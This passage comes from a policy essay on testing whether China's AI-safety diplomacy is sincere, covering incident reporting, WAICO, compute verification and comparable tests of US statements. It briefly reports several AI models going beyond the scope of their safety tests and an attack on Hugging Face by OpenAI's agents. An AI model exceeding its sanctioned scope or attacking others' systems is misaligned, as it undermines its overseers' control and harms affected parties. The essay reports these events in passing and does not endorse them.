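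Sudden events can help separate strategic motives from concern about AI's dangers. A new American chip restriction worsens China's position overnight without making AI more dangerous, while an accident in an American laboratory reveals danger without much worsening China's position. Researchers could compare Chinese statements in the eight weeks before and after each event. This doesn't always work, because events can overlap. The Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents and the release of Kimi K3 both happened in July 2026, so nobody could say which had influenced Chinese officials that autumn.

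The test also depends on how much China would gain from an American pause, which may be less than most people assume. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind the leader gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the supply of new ideas shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. With as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. These figures come from an invented scenario, but they suggest that China would gain more from tricking America into a pause if it had more chips. Researchers should therefore track the gap in computing power as well as the gap between models.

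This test is better at detecting real concern than deception, because a deceptive government and an openly self-interested one would both change their requests as China grew stronger. The only difference is that the deceptive government would have hidden its reasons earlier.

#### WAICO's rules and conduct

Evidence on WAICO would come from its founding agreement, budget, staff list, voting record and training courses. Researchers could count how often its decisions go against China and how many of its courses teach only Chinese tools. They could also compare members' purchases of Chinese AI with those of similar countries that did not join. If the Chinese share of AI contracts rose from 40 to 60 per cent among members and from 40 to 55 per cent among non-members, WAICO could account for about five points of the members' rise.

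Greater sales would fit both self-interest and deception. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask officials in countries such as Laos and Kazakhstan what China had told them when they joined WAICO, and then check whether it was true. Complaints from WAICO's own staff might be the most revealing evidence. In June 2023 Bob Pickard, the Canadian head of communications at the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated the bank. The bank denied this and said an internal review had found no evidence. China holds about 26 per cent of the bank's votes, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority, but every member could read that rule before joining.

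The test would take years, and some members would be unreliable sources because the governments of Belarus and Iran have their own reasons to praise anything that China leads.

#### The incident channel

The United States proposed the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

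Earlier lines of communication between China and the United States have not always worked. Lim and Kok note that American officials could not reach Chinese officials in 1999 after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that the new system would not require trust, because it relies on both countries being vulnerable to the same dangers. He wants each side to name contacts, agree on how to classify incidents and set procedures for emergencies.

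The test would compare the accidents China reported through the channel with Chinese accidents that became public in other ways. There will probably be accidents to compare. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those that went beyond the intended scope of their safety tests in 2026.

Suppose five serious Chinese accidents come to light over two years. An analyst thinks a sincere government would have had a 60 per cent chance of reporting each one, and a deceptive government a 20 per cent chance. If China had reported four of the five, the evidence would favour sincerity by about 40 to 1. If it had reported none, the evidence would favour deception by 32 to 1. These ratios are too large because they treat the five cases as independent, when one policy of silence could explain all of them.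 Even if the ratios were much smaller, China's reporting record would be stronger evidence than a speech.

Outsiders could run this test only if the two governments published how many alerts they had sent. A lack of alerts might also mean that a company had not told the ministry. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan was missing a key element, the private sector, where most of these accidents happen.

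Who China sends to talks would also help test the claim. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, used OpenAI's Astra model to help draft a proposal for a permanent dialogue. He thinks the Chinese side should include the army, the intelligence and police ministries, and the Central National Security Commission. Civilian regulators can't answer for a military system, so sending only them would be weak evidence that China wanted to deal with the most serious dangers.

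#### Verified limits and evaluations

Accepting checks on its most advanced AI would be the clearest sign China could give that it is sincere, because a government that planned to cheat would have much more to lose from them than an honest one. For each offer of inspections, joint tests or chip counts, researchers would record who made it, what they wanted in return and how the other side replied. A refusal would be the strongest evidence of deception if the offer covered both countries equally and protected commercial secrets.

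Honest governments also refuse inspectors. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. For example, an inspector who can confirm that a Chinese data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how to sabotage the data centre.

### What outsiders could check

David Sacks objected that the United States could not verify a deal with China to restrain AI. His objection applies more to some commitments than to others. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: watching data centres that governments have declared, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden data centres. They think the first two are feasible and that verification is most likely to fail at the third.

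At a declared site, inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared computation to see whether the results match. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off. Tracking new chips would be easier than tracking most goods, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips and only three companies make the fast memory those chips need. China's own chipmakers would also have to be supervised.

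Data centres are harder to find if they are small or deliberately hidden. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. A program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in a test sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government deliberately hiding its work could have a secret site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

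How much this matters depends on the limit. Four published proposals would ban training runs that use more than a certain number of calculations, from 10^24 in the strictest to 10^27 in the two loosest. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If hidden chips ran at 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 of them would exceed the strictest limit in three days but would need about eight years to exceed the loosest. With 100,000 chips, that would take less than ten months. A ban on only the largest training runs is therefore much easier to check than a stricter one. But better methods reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous model, so governments would have to lower the limit over time.

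In Gan's model, monitors have to catch a breach early enough for the other country to respond, and the time available shrinks during a pause because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. The agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost means the agreement never works.

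Rivals have agreed to intrusive checks before. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's missile bases, as perhaps the closest parallel. Those inspectors counted weapons, whereas AI inspectors would also have to find out what a chip was doing. Foreign scientists could measure the banned gas CFC-11 in the air, but AI training leaves nothing there to measure.

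Some commitments still cannot be checked, such as a promise that a person will approve every military target. Bans on research are also hard to monitor, because a few people with ordinary computers can test many ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing detection methods could help evaders.

The work on verification also has large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 chips is roughly the smallest detectable site comes from a single public analysis, and they do not cover how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement. No government has built such a system. Sacks is right that the United States could not verify a broad agreement today, but a limit on the largest training runs, with inspectors at declared sites, looks feasible if both governments want it. If China rejected such an offer and kept asking for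 promises nobody could check, that would be moderate evidence of deception.

### The same tests for American statements

A test for deception is of little use if honest governments would also fail it. One way to estimate how often they would is to apply the same tests to American statements.

Comparing Chinese statements with similar American ones would quickly raise suspicions about the American ones too. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in command of AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*,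 2026). In July, the former American diplomat Jeannette Chu had defended the talks by saying that without them the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Many people in Washington would have quoted the same remark about America from a retired Chinese diplomat as proof that the talks were a trap.

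There are innocent explanations. Trump rejected global rules, which are different from talks between two governments, and Chu no longer speaks for the United States. An analyst who accepts these explanations has to accept similar ones for China.

The other tests would also give grounds for suspicion if applied to the United States. The American government has an official programme to export American AI hardware and software as a package, and Trump, who opposes outside controls, would probably also oppose foreign inspectors in American laboratories.

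Suppose an analyst assumes that a sincere government would show a particular warning sign 10 per cent of the time and a deceptive government 80 per cent of the time. If he starts at even odds and China shows the sign, he puts the probability of deception at 89 per cent. He then finds the same sign in half of American statements, although he thinks the Americans are sincere. If he raises the rate for sincere governments to 50 per cent, the probability of deception falls to 62 per cent.

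The comparison is imperfect because American officials contradict one another in public much more than Chinese officials do, which would raise the American rate. The United States is also ahead in AI, so it has less reason to ask others to slow down, and nobody has shown that its statements are always sincere. Adding Britain, France and India would give a fairer estimate, particularly for the test of relative position, because all three are behind the United States in AI.

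### Naming the evidence in advance

People on each side of the dispute could publish what would change their minds, with a date and somebody to judge the result.

Those who think China is deceiving others could agree that it would count heavily against their claim if China reported a serious accident that Washington would not otherwise have discovered, or accepted regular chip audits without demanding an end to export controls. A Chinese rule restricting autonomous weapons that its army wants would also count against the claim, though less if nobody could check compliance.

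People who think China sincerely fears AI could name evidence that would change their minds, such as a series of hidden accidents or a Chinese refusal to accept equal inspections on terms that China had earlier requested. A leaked memo revealing a plan to deceive should persuade almost anyone, if experts confirmed that it was genuine.

The self-interest reading also needs to be testable. Its supporters could say which Chinese concession, made for little in return, would change their minds, and how they would recognise hidden aims.

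They should also all attach probabilities to these events. If a hawk and a defender of China both think there is only a 5 per cent chance that Beijing will accept inspectors by the end of 2028, a refusal won't help show which of them is right. If the defender says 40 per cent and the hawk says 5, a refusal favours the hawk, who gave it a 95 per cent chance against the defender's 60. If no government invites China to accept inspectors on equal terms, their absence from Chinese data centres in 2028 will not be evidence of deception.
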